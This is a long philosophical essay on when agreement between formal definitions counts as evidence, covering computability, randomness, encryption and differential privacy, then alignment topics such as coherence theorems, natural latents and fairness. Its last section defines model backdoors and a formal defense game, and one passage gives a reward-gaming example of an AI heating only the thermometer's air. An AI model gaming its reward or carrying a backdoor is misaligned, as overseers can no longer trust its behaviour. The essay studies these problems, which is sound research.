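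At Princeton, Alonzo Church and his student Stephen Kleene studied the *λ-definable* functions, whose values come from repeatedly substituting one expression into another. The class looked small at first, and Church was nearly convinced that it left out the function that subtracts 1 from a number, until Kleene found a way to define it in 1932. After that, every function they tried turned out to be λ-definable, and Church proposed that the λ-definable functions were exactly the ones an effective method can compute. Kurt Gödel called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church offered to prove that λ-definability covered any definition Gödel could suggest that seemed even partly satisfactory.

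In 1934 Gödel described the *general recursive* functions, which are defined by systems of equations. Church and Kleene proved that these are exactly the λ-definable functions. Church argued in 1936 that the agreement of two such different and equally natural definitions strengthened the case for both.

Gödel still had doubts, although one of the two definitions was his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, he seems to have accepted Church's claim only after he saw Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Turing asked what a person calculating on paper could do in a single step. They can tell apart only finitely many symbols, see only a few squares of paper at once, and shift attention only a limited distance. They change one square at a time and have finitely many states of mind. Turing argued that a simple machine could imitate anyone who works within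 these limits, and he proved that his machines compute exactly the λ-definable functions. Gödel called this analysis correct "beyond any doubt". Church said it had the advantage of making the link with the ordinary notion of calculability immediately evident.

So the definitions already agreed before Turing's paper, and one of the people best placed to judge that agreement found it insufficient. Defenders of what is now called the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines can carry out every effective method, cite both Turing's analysis and the agreement of the definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often consider the agreement very strong evidence, though Kleene didn't. He wrote in 1952 that it strongly indicated the class of functions was "fundamental", but a class can be fundamental without being the one the definitions were meant to capture.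 Emil Post, who had a definition of his own, complained that Church had disguised a working hypothesis as a definition, which would blind people to the need to keep testing it.

*Confluence and Classification* (Chen 2024) compares this history with the evidence for atoms. Different ways of calculating atomic weights agreed by 1860, but the existence of atoms wasn't settled until Jean Perrin's experiments in the early twentieth century. Perrin had 13 ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The philosophers Penelope Maddy and Robert Hudson both argue that his close study of small particles jostling in a liquid settled the question, not the few extra measurements. In both cases, agreement became more convincing once someone had independent grounds for saying what the methods were agreeing about.

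### Agreement on too small a class

The logician Georg Kreisel objected that agreement does not rule out a systematic error. If everyone who tries to define "computable" overlooks the same kind of computation, their definitions can all agree and still be wrong.

The *primitive recursive* functions show how this could happen. They are built up from very simple functions, mainly by rules that calculate the value at n + 1 from the value at n. For example, (n + 1)! is (n + 1) × n!. In 1935 Rózsa Péter asked whether more generous rules would produce more functions. The basic rule uses only one previous value, but it can still produce the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two, because a single number can store a pair. If 2⁵ × 3⁸ stands for the pair 5 and 8, the next step reads off the exponents and produces 2⁸ × 3¹³. Péter proved that neither rules using many earlier values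 nor a certain kind of nested rule will produce new functions. She also found that a stripped-down version of the basic rule gives the same class.

The class of primitive recursive functions is too small, although someone who knew only these results might have concluded that it was the right one. We can list the definitions of all primitive recursive functions of one variable as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, and define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Anyone can calculate g(n) by finding definition number n, following it, and adding 1. But g differs from every fₙ at n, so it isn't on the list.

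Chen presents Péter's results as an example of how robust computability is to attempts to extend it. The results seem to illustrate Kreisel's worry better, because the class that Péter's additions failed to enlarge left out functions that anyone could compute.

Kleene tried the same diagonal argument on the λ-definable functions when he first heard Church's proposal, and he came to accept the proposal when the argument failed. Turing machines show why it fails. A list of all programs includes some that never finish, and no program can separate these from the rest. Suppose program number d is written to compute g by running program n on input n and adding 1. On input d it would have to output one more than its own output, so it never finishes, and there is no contradiction. Gödel called the failure of the diagonal argument here "a kind of miracle".

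Changing the machine itself doesn't enlarge the class either. Karel de Leeuw and his co-authors showed in 1956 that if a machine that flips coins can produce a whole sequence of bits correctly with some positive probability, however small, then an ordinary machine can compute that sequence too. After some finite run of flips, the coin-flipping machine's chance of success must be above three quarters, and an ordinary program can have that run built in. To find any particular bit, the program simulates all possible further flips in parallel until more than half of them, weighted by probability, give the same answer. This always finds the correct bit, because the right answer eventually passes one half and the wrong one never can.

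These attempts are direct searches for the systematic error. Failing to find one is stronger evidence than another equivalent definition from someone who made the same assumptions.

### Squeezing arguments

Kreisel also devised a kind of argument that can rule out a shared error. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, sets out its form. Let I be an informal notion, S a formal condition that is clearly sufficient for it, and N a formal condition that is clearly necessary. The argument has three premises:

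- Everything that satisfies S falls under I.
- Everything that falls under I satisfies N.
- Everything that satisfies N also satisfies S.

It follows that S, I and N apply to exactly the same things. The first two premises are usually easy to satisfy and establish little on their own. For example, anyone seven foot six is tall and nobody under four foot six is, but that leaves the heights in between undecided. The third premise, a mathematical theorem, rules out undecided cases.

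Kreisel's example was logical validity, for arguments in the standard formal language of "all", "some", "and" and "not". Let S mean that an argument has a proof in a standard system. Each rule of the system is plainly valid, so whatever it proves is valid too. Let N mean that an argument has no counterexample among the natural numbers. "All A are B, so all B are A" fails N, because we can take A to be the multiples of 4 and B to be the even numbers. An argument with such a counterexample plainly isn't valid. The usual proof of the completeness theorem for this logic shows that every argument without such a counterexample has a proof, which is the third premise.

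An ordinary equivalence compares one formal definition with another, so it can't reveal an error they share. In a squeezing argument, a shared error would make one of the first two premises false. If both formal conditions are too narrow, N isn't necessary, and a critic can look for something that falls under I but violates N. If both are too broad, the critic can look for something that satisfies S but doesn't fall under I. These premises still rest on judgment, but each is weaker than the claim that a definition is exactly right.

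Smith stresses that the informal notion needs sharpening first. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is a valid argument, or whether "can be computed" means by people or by machines, or under which laws of physics. Church's thesis is about a sharper notion, computation by an agent of fixed ability who follows step-by-step instructions with unlimited time and paper. For this notion, the general recursive functions can serve as S, and N has to come from an analysis like Turing's. Smith thinks that Turing's own conditions are slightly too strict, since people insert extra pages and throw old ones away, so their workspace doesn't keep the fixed shape of a tape. He therefore looks for looser conditions that are still strong enough to prove the third premise.

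The encryption equivalence can serve as that theorem. Let I be secrecy from an efficient eavesdropper who has only the public key and the ciphertext. Semantic security looks sufficient for I, since the eavesdropper learns nothing about the message that they couldn't have guessed. Indistinguishability looks necessary, since a scheme that lets an eavesdropper tell "attack" from "retreat" isn't keeping the message secret. If both premises hold, the proof that indistinguishability implies semantic security makes I equivalent to both definitions. This argument is better than the one from agreement alone because it makes clear which premises a critic would have to deny. Goldreich's preference for ordinary programs over circuits gives one reason to deny that indistinguishability is necessary, since a distinguishable pair of messages may do no harm if nobody can find it. The sharpened notion would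 also have to include side information, such as an earlier leak about the message.

We can't easily make a similar argument for differential privacy. It isn't clearly necessary for privacy, because releasing the exact number of heads among a million unknown coin flips isn't differentially private, yet reveals almost nothing about any one flip. It also isn't clearly sufficient, as the example of Bob's infectious family showed. Someone could define "privacy" more precisely to mean that one person's record has little effect on the output, but that is already very close to the formal definition.

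### Several notions of randomness, each with its own agreement

The agreement between definitions of randomness is similarly impressive, but several philosophers and mathematicians deny that it shows the definitions are correct. These definitions try to say when a single infinite sequence of zeros and ones is random. Probability doesn't answer this directly, because fair coin flips produce each sequence with probability zero.

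Consider a sequence in which every bit appears twice in a row, such as 00 11 11 00 11. There are three ways to say what is wrong with it:

- A statistical test can reject it, because only a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of all strings of 2n bits have this pattern.
- A computer can compress it, because about n bits are enough to describe the first 2n.
- A gambler can get rich from it. By staking everything on every second bit, the gambler doubles their money each time and has 2ⁿ times as much after 2n bits.

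All three measure the same regularity. With the right technical details, the sequences that pass every computable series of tests are the same ones that no program can compress much, and the same ones that no gambler can exploit without limit. Mathematicians call them *Martin-Löf random*, after Per Martin-Löf, who published the testing version in 1966. In a standard textbook passage quoted by Chen, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi say this agreement is evidence that Martin-Löf's definition matches the intuitive notion. Jean-Paul Delahaye gave the name "Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis" to the claim that they match, by analogy with Church's thesis.

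The equivalence instead gave one of the people who proved it a reason to doubt the definition. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) describes how Claus-Peter Schnorr established the betting version and found it counter-intuitive, because it allows gamblers whose winnings we can only approximate from below. We can compute better and better lower limits on those winnings, but we never know how close the limits are. Schnorr saw no evident reason to allow approximations from below but not from above, so he proposed a stricter kind of test, which fewer sequences fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* quotes his rival thesis for the resulting notion. Restating a definition can expose an assumption that was easy to miss in the original, so an equivalence can also count against the definitions it connects.

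Christopher Porter argued in 2021 that equivalences between definitions of randomness are not evidence that any of them captures the intuitive notion. As Chen quotes him, an argument from equivalence is convincing only if there is a single cluster of equivalent definitions. Porter thinks that computability has only one serious candidate, but randomness has several, each with its own equivalent definitions.

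One rival, *2-randomness*, gives the tests, the compressor and the gambler the answers to the halting problem (which programs eventually stop). The three approaches again agree, but they count fewer sequences as random. One example is the probability that a program chosen by coin flips halts. Its binary digits are Martin-Löf random in the standard setup, but they aren't 2-random, because someone who knows which programs halt can calculate every digit. Three agreeing definitions support each verdict, so the number of agreeing definitions doesn't show which is correct.

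*On the close interaction between algorithmic randomness and constructive/computable measure theory* (2018) shows that Martin-Löf randomness, Schnorr randomness and computable randomness can each be characterized naturally by theorems from analysis, so the rivals aren't just artificial variations. In many of these theorems, a property holds at almost every point, and a notion of randomness can pick out exactly the points at which every computable case of the theorem holds. Some theorems, such as the strong law of large numbers, by which the proportion of heads tends to one half, don't correspond to any notion of randomness.

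Porter had already suggested in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016) that we should judge a definition by whether it captures this kind of typical behaviour, not by whether it matches the intuitive conception. Which definition to use then depends on which theorem someone cares about. This fits how the field developed, since according to Porter's *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020), recent reasons for defining randomness have moved away from the original aim of providing a foundation for probability theory.

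He takes the equivalences to show *schematic equivalence*. The three approaches form a template that leaves open which resources the tests, compressors and gamblers may use. Different choices of resources give different notions, and the approaches agree within each notion, after suitable changes to the details. The template explains why the many definitions belong together, and researchers can use it to decide which equivalences to look for next, but it doesn't determine which resources to choose.

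A critic could object that computability also has more than one cluster of equivalent definitions. The primitive recursive functions have one, and so do the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Chen quotes Michael Sipser's textbook statement that all reasonable deterministic models of computation can simulate each other with only a polynomial slowdown. Porter can reply that nobody proposes either class as a definition of what is computable in principle. That seems right, but the reply relies on what we already know about the informal notion of computability, partly from Turing. We can't tell from the equivalences which clusters are serious candidates.

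Porter's template also fits encryption, where the blank is what the attacker can do. Semantic security and indistinguishability agree for an eavesdropper with unlimited time, for an efficient eavesdropper, and for an attacker who can have ciphertexts decrypted. This agreement supports the idea that hiding every function of a message and making two messages indistinguishable are the same goal, but it doesn't support any particular list of the attacker's powers. In differential privacy, the blank includes the choice of neighbours and the values of ε and δ, since the testing theorem holds for all of them.

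### What the agreement is meant to support

Chen points out that people cite the same equivalences to support very different claims. His 2026 paper covers three practical uses, and he leaves correctness, fruitfulness and robustness to a sequel.

The most modest use of agreement between definitions is to guess that the next definition will agree too. Post predicted in 1936 that his definition of computability would be equivalent to the existing ones, and he was right. Cryptographers also assumed, correctly, that semantic security and indistinguishability would stay equivalent under chosen-ciphertext attacks. But the corresponding guess for computational differential privacy is false if the cryptographic assumptions behind the counterexample hold.

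Agreement can also reassure readers that an informal proof is rigorous. A textbook can describe an algorithm in ordinary words because readers know somebody could translate it into a Turing machine or any other standard model. This requires only that the translations exist, not that the Church–Turing thesis is true.

Chen's third use is to show that a result doesn't depend on how someone chose to represent the problem. Finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once is hard in general, but it becomes trivial if the file describing the network happens to list the points in the order of such a route. A definition can depend on the same kind of accident. An early definition of quantum computers, from 1993, allowed any numbers as the machine's transition amplitudes, which determine the probabilities of its steps, so someone could store the answers to unsolvable problems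 in the digits of those numbers. Leonard Adleman and his co-authors proved that such machines could decide sets that no ordinary computer can, and the journal version of the definition allowed only numbers that a computer can calculate efficiently. In encryption, the four variants of indistinguishability under chosen-ciphertext attack looked like different ways of writing the same rule, but most of them turned out to disagree.

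When Micali and colleagues called their formalization right, they were claiming that it was correct, which goes beyond all three uses. In his thesis, Chen separates correctness from the weaker conclusion that a concept is worth studying. An unexpected equivalence can justify years of research even if no informal notion ever existed for the definitions to capture. Porter's schematic equivalence and Kleene's word "fundamental" both support this weaker conclusion.

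### A Bayesian illustration

A simple calculation shows when agreement should count as evidence of correctness. The numbers are invented for illustration and don't measure anything. Suppose two people each write a definition, and there are three possibilities:

- *Right notion*: there is one right notion, and both people are trying to define it.
- *Shared error*: both people are heading for the same wrong notion, because of an assumption they share.
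- *No common target*: the two definitions aren't aimed at the same thing.

Suppose the prior probability is 0.3 that both people are aiming at the right notion, 0.1 that both are aiming at the same wrong notion, and 0.6 that they have no common target. If each person has an 80% chance of hitting the notion they are aiming at, two people with a common target will agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Suppose that without a common target, their definitions agree by luck 5% of the time. The overall probability of agreement is then 0.192 + 0.064 + 0.03 = 0.286. If the definitions do agree, the probability that both people were aiming at the right notion is 0.192 / 0.286, or about 67%.

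The last two columns of the table assume instead that the authors keep adjusting their definitions to try to make them agree. The chance of agreement is then 0.95 if the definitions share a target, whether that target is right or wrong, and 0.5 if they don't.

| Possibility | Before | After independent agreement | Chance of agreement with adjustment | After adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
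| Right notion | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Shared error | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| No common target | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Independent agreement more than doubles the probability that the definitions capture the right notion, but it also more than doubles the probability that they share an error. The odds between the two stay at 3 to 1, which illustrates Kreisel's objection. More definitions of the same kind wouldn't change those odds. Even if a hundred of them agreed and ruled out the possibility that the definitions have no common target, the probability that they capture the right notion would be at most 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

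### Five tests

The calculation suggests that agreement is stronger evidence when the definitions have separate motivations. If one person derives both definitions from the same idea, they are likely to agree whether or not the idea is good. A common origin also makes a shared error more likely from the start.

The equivalence proof should be nontrivial. If one definition only rewords the other, they are certain to agree under all three possibilities, so proving that they agree leaves the probability of the right notion at 0.3.

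The definitions should have needed *little adjustment* to agree. Church and Post both predicted agreement before anyone had proved it, so they couldn't have arranged it afterwards. Chen discusses an example of the opposite approach from dynamical systems. Matthew Foreman wanted to make precise the claim that any two ways of representing a certain class of systems are equivalent. He chose his definition of "equivalent" partly because a stricter one had easy counterexamples, and he added a condition to his definition of a representation to exclude strange cases. This is a sensible way to find a good theorem, but the resulting agreement is weak evidence that the definitions match what we had in mind beforehand.

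The definitions should make different modelling assumptions. Of the five tests, only this one directly separates the right notion from a shared error. Suppose two definitions share so few assumptions that the same mistake would lead them to agree only 16% of the time, instead of 64%. Independent agreement then raises the probability of the right notion to about 81%, and its odds against a shared error from 3:1 to 12:1. Coin-flipping machines provided some evidence of this kind for computability, since they drop the assumption that each step is fully determined.

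Finally, there should be *known cases where the definitions could have disagreed*. The illustration assumed that definitions without a common target agree only 5% of the time. Such a low figure is more believable if the same two ideas disagree in a similar setting, since this shows that their agreement isn't automatic.

The table applies these tests to the main equivalences for encryption and differential privacy.

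| Test | Semantic security and indistinguishability | (ε, δ)-differential privacy and its testing form |
|---|---|---|
| Separate motivations | Weak, but better with Yao's definition | Weak |
| Proof with content | Fairly strong | Weak |
| Little adjustment | Mixed | Strong |
| Different modelling assumptions | Weak | Weak |
| Could have disagreed | Strong | Moderate |

Goldwasser and Micali wrote two of the three encryption definitions, so the motivations were not very separate, though Yao's definition helps. The equivalence proof is not trivial, since a competent person could have doubted the result. The original definitions agreed only after they were adjusted in 1986, but the adjustments had a good practical reason of their own. Functional encryption and selective opening attacks show that the same ideas can lead to definitions that are not equivalent. However, all three definitions assume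 the same eavesdropper. If 0.2 is a reasonable guess for the probability that such definitions would agree without a common target, and the other numbers stay the same, the probability that the notion is right rises from 0.3 to about 0.51.

The testing form of differential privacy matches the original without adjustment, since it has the same ε and δ and covers the same mechanisms. Such a form isn't guaranteed to exist, as Rényi differential privacy has no equivalent testing form. Otherwise this equivalence is weak evidence, because the testing form is close to a rewording of the original. If the two definitions would agree with probability 0.95 when both capture the right notion and 0.9 when they don't, their agreement raises the probability that they capture it only from 0.3 to 0.31.

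The Bayesian version of differential privacy is somewhat better evidence. It allows observers with any beliefs about the dataset, and it nearly agrees with the original when δ = 0. This is some reason to think that the testing form's all-knowing observer is a harmless simplification. It is no reason to think that replacing one person's record is the right comparison, because both versions use that comparison.

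### Rogaway's standards

Rogaway would question the calculation. Since he thinks that people invent definitions, he has no obvious use for the hypothesis that there is one right notion. He judges a definition by whether people later use it to design schemes, prove theorems and find attacks, and by whether its core idea survives when others vary the details.

Indistinguishability meets these standards very well. Cryptographers also use its core idea, an adversary who has to tell two experiments apart, to define pseudorandom generators, security under chosen-ciphertext attack and safe encryption of key-dependent messages. Differential privacy uses a closely related idea. On Rogaway's view, the four incompatible chosen-ciphertext variants could be a normal part of working out an idea, though they are a problem for anyone who expects a single correct definition.

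But the pattern's survival through variation doesn't show that each variation is right. When cryptographers carried it over to functional encryption, a scheme could satisfy the resulting definition even though it let every keyholder read every message. Popularity can also sustain itself. Researchers choose the definition with the most existing proofs and tools, so it's hard to tell from a count of papers whether a definition is good or just convenient.

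Later use has an advantage over equivalence proofs, though, because it exposes a definition to things it leaves out, such as servers that report errors. For example, designers' mistakes gave Rogaway a reason to change the definition and move to authenticated encryption, even though the equivalence theorem was still true.

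## Alignment results that link separately motivated definitions

For about fifteen years, alignment researchers have used an argument from agreement to support expected utility as a model of advanced AI. More recent results connect definitions of shared concepts, fairness and protection against hidden misbehaviour.

### Expected utility and the coherence theorems

An agent maximizes expected utility if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. If every capable AI had to fit this description, people could predict something about these systems before anyone built one.

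In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that a large family of "coherence theorems" point to the same core properties. The theorems start from an agent that avoids *dominated strategies*. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

Suppose someone prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accept free swaps for onion and for mushroom. They end up with the slice they started with and a penny less.

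In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 fewer apples than she started with and no more oranges. Her trades don't fit any fixed price, because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for less. If she had instead chosen the most valuable basket available at some fixed positive prices, her choice couldn't have been dominated, because a basket with more of one fruit and no less of the other would have been worth more.

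Arbital's *Coherence theorems* distinguishes theorems about dominated strategies from theorems that map decisions or beliefs with certain properties onto a mathematical structure. The main results include both kinds. The table follows Elliott Thornley's summary in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023).

| Result | What it is about | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences between lotteries with given probabilities | The preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms |
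| Savage's theorem | Preferences from which the theorem also constructs the probabilities | A similar result with a different set of axioms |
| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief | Someone can offer bets that guarantee the agent a loss exactly when its beliefs break the rules of probability, or of updating on evidence |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Policies for acting on observations, given complete and transitive preferences | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero |

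The four axioms in the first row are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity rules out circular preferences like those in the pizza example. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the agent prefers. Continuity means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

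These results overlap but aren't equivalent. An agent can satisfy all four axioms whenever someone tells it the odds, and still believe that a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. It would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads and 70 cents for one worth a dollar on tails, spending $1.30 for a guaranteed dollar. Conversely, someone whose beliefs obey every rule of probability can have circular preferences, such as preferring one pizza to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

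The complete class theorem comes closest to what Yudkowsky needs. Suppose a picnicker must choose a plan before knowing the weather. The museum scores 10 in rain and 0 in sunshine, the park scores 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, and a café scores 4 either way. Flipping a coin between the museum and the park scores 5 on average in any weather, so the café is dominated. The café is also not the best plan at any probability of rain, because the plan that suits the likelier weather always scores at least 5 on average. If the café scored 6, it would be undominated and would be the best plan when the chance of rain is 50%. But scoring outcomes this way requires that the picnicker can compare every outcome with every other.

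### Thornley's objection and the replies

Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The theorems that derive expected utility assume complete preferences, which he thinks an agent could do without.

Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still prefer neither, they have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, which violates completeness.

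The usual argument against gaps is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. The person starts with the egg and the extra dollar, and swaps them for the album, since they don't prefer the egg and dollar to the album. They then swap the album for the egg alone, since they don't prefer the album to the egg, and have lost a dollar. Thornley replies that they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg and dollar, they would keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than what they gave up. This policy never requires them to act against a preference, provided that their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming, and they can predict their own later choices.

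Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but three of those arguments assume the remaining axiom, completeness. Thornley concludes that if the argument for completeness fails, the other three lose their support too.

A commenter on Thornley's post replied that all theorems have assumptions, and offered a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for switching from any possible world to any other, and nobody can profit by leading it around a circle of switches. If the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand money to move from 3 back to 1, or someone could profit by leading it around that circle. Thornley accepted the theorem but said that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than establishing expected utility maximization. The commenter acknowledged that the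 theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch.

By the end they agreed on the mathematics, but not on whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had only left out an assumption, as people often do when they describe a theorem in English. Yudkowsky's general formula is also looser than the claim that Thornley attacks. Under that formula, avoiding a particular kind of self-defeat gives an agent a particular kind of coherence, which fits the fruit example well. But he also writes of "the full structure of expected utility spotlighted by all the coherence theorems", which implies a stronger claim.

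Part of the dispute depends on what counts as an outcome. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour fits a utility function that rates that history above all others. The person who keeps the album because they once turned down A also maximizes utility, if utility may depend on what they turned down. But then maximizing expected utility is consistent with every history of behaviour, so we can't tell from it alone whether an AI will be goal-directed.

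The coherence theorems have separate motivations, since they concern gambles, beliefs and the use of observations, but they share modelling assumptions, which weakens the argument from their agreement. Even Dutch book arguments usually assume something like completeness, because they give the agent a single price for each bet. Without that assumption, an agent might buy tickets that pay a dollar on heads or tails only below 40 cents, and sell them only above 60. If it buys one of each, it pays less than 80 cents for a certain dollar. If it sells one of each, it receives more than $1.20 and pays out a dollar. No combination of these trades guarantees it a loss, even though it has no single probability for heads. Kreisel's worry about a shared error therefore applies to the coherence theorems.

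### Natural latents

People who want an AI to protect something need it to have a concept that corresponds to theirs. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model of the world.

They suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Alice wants a latent that she could work out from Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. Two conditions matter:

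- *Mediation*: once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are two cards from the same pack. All cards in a pack share a colour, red or blue, and each has its own random digit. The colour is a natural latent because we can learn it from either card, and the cards are independent once we know it.

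Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents satisfy mediation, and prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy. The argument that redundancy is enough is short when the conditions hold exactly. Alice can calculate her latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always match. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are too. Independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

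For the converse, Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because the two are independent given either one. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If her latent were the colour and the first card's digit, Bob could use the second card as his latent, and nobody could recover the digit from it.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorems also cover approximations. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the experiment with the same coin. All biases are equally likely beforehand. Someone who sees the second batch has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with one bit for a fair flip. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty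 about the majority. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from nearly fair coins.

This result resembles the equivalence between the two forms of perfect secrecy. The proof is short, and the same people wrote both definitions, but the goal of translation is stated without reference to redundancy, so a competent reader could have doubted the connection. More surprisingly, the result also implies that a natural latent is both the smallest variable that accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common and the largest variable that can be learned from either one alone. "Smallest" here means that any other variable that accounts for what they have in common determines the natural latent.

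These two descriptions need not describe the same variable. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the yes-or-no answers of two neighbours who agree three times out of four, with each answer equally common. The only variable we can work out with certainty from either answer alone is a constant, which accounts for none of the agreement. A smallest variable that accounts for the agreement would also have to be one we could work out from either answer alone, so there isn't one. No exact natural latent exists, and the theorem does not guarantee that Alice can translate anything.

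Even where a natural latent exists, the guarantee may not help a person understand an AI. The AI may predict things the person can't, and the theorem applies only where their predictions agree. Wentworth and Lorell add that the agents must still find out which words refer to which latents. The theorem also doesn't limit how much computation the translation takes. An AI's latent could determine a human concept the way a ciphertext and public key determine a message, in which case recovering the concept would take too long to be practical.

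Optimization can also break the conditions for a natural latent. A standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which can be measured from any small part of the gas. An AI rewarded for a high thermometer reading can heat only the air around the thermometer. Different parts of the room then have different temperatures, so the concept both agents shared, a single temperature, no longer describes the room.

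### Response incentives and counterfactual fairness

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) connects a concept for analysing AI systems with an existing definition of fairness. The paper represents a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In its example, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades. An applicant's race affects which high school they attend, which affects their education and therefore their grades. Gender has no effect on grades. The program receives the applicant's gender and high school as inputs and is optimized only for accuracy.

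A policy *responds* to a variable if changing that variable, and letting the consequences follow, would change the decision in at least one case. A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. In the example, race can have one because it affects the high school, which an accurate program uses, but gender can't because an optimal program can ignore it. Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. For example, designers may want an AI to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button.

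Matt Kusner and others introduced *counterfactual fairness* in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair if changing a person's sensitive attribute, such as race, would not change the probability of any decision about them, given the information the policy had about them. By the theorem, an attribute has a response incentive if and only if every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to it.

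The theorem has to cover all optimal policies because the definitions can classify a single policy differently. Suppose a policy flips a coin, and accepts men on heads and women on tails. Everyone has a 50% chance, so the policy is counterfactually fair. But for any particular flip, changing the applicant's gender would reverse the decision, so the policy responds to gender.

The proof removes this kind of randomness. Everitt and colleagues start with a fair optimal policy, list the decisions in a fixed order, and always take the first one that the policy might have made. The new policy is still optimal, since an optimal policy randomizes only among equally good decisions. Fairness is supposed to ensure that changing the attribute doesn't change which decisions the original policy might make, so that the new policy doesn't respond to the attribute.

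This last step can fail if some value of the attribute never occurs. Suppose a university with no foreign applicants places people in arts or science. Applicants come in four equally common types. Type 1 can succeed only in arts and type 4 only in science, while types 2 and 3 do equally well in either. A domestic applicant's form reveals "type 1", "type 4" or "type 2 or 3". A foreign applicant's form would reveal only "type 1 or 2" or "type 3 or 4".

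One optimal policy flips a coin for "type 2 or 3" and would put "type 1 or 2" in arts and "type 3 or 4" in science. It is counterfactually fair because an applicant whose form reads "type 2 or 3" would have an even chance of arts whatever their nationality. Yet every optimal policy responds to nationality. An optimal policy that ignored it would have to place foreign applicants of types 1 and 4 correctly, and so would put type 2 in arts and type 3 in science. But if those type 2 and type 3 applicants were domestic, their forms would be identical and the policy couldn't separate them. Nationality therefore has a response incentive, even though a fair optimal policy exists.

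The problem disappears if nothing in the diagram influences the attribute and each of its values sometimes occurs, as with race and gender in the grade example. The theorem therefore needs a small repair, as the encryption definitions did after the all-zero message.

The repaired result is useful in practice because response incentives identify where accuracy *requires* unfairness. The older test for counterfactual fairness checks only whether the attribute can influence the decision through some chain of causes, and both race and gender can. In the example, the incentive to respond to race disappears if the program loses access to the high school.

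The result is weaker evidence that either definition is right. Different people proposed the two ideas, but both depend on whether a decision would change if an attribute changed, and both use the same kind of causal model. Someone who thinks it is fair to judge applicants by their school, even though race affects which school they attend, would reject the fairness definition, and the theorem gives them no reason to reconsider. The theorem also covers only problems with one decision. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes existing work on incentives as limited to one agent and one decision, and proposes a framework that might extend that work.

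### Defending against backdoors

A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it misbehave on a particular input, the trigger, while leaving it almost the same everywhere else. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define protection against backdoors with a game much like the one for indistinguishability. It concerns a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

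1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a function f from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at the trigger, but on a random input it may differ with probability at most ε.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and must tell which.

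The defender can examine the function's full description and test it on random inputs. A class is *ε-defendable* with a given confidence if some strategy wins at least that often against every attacker. (This ε has nothing to do with differential privacy.)

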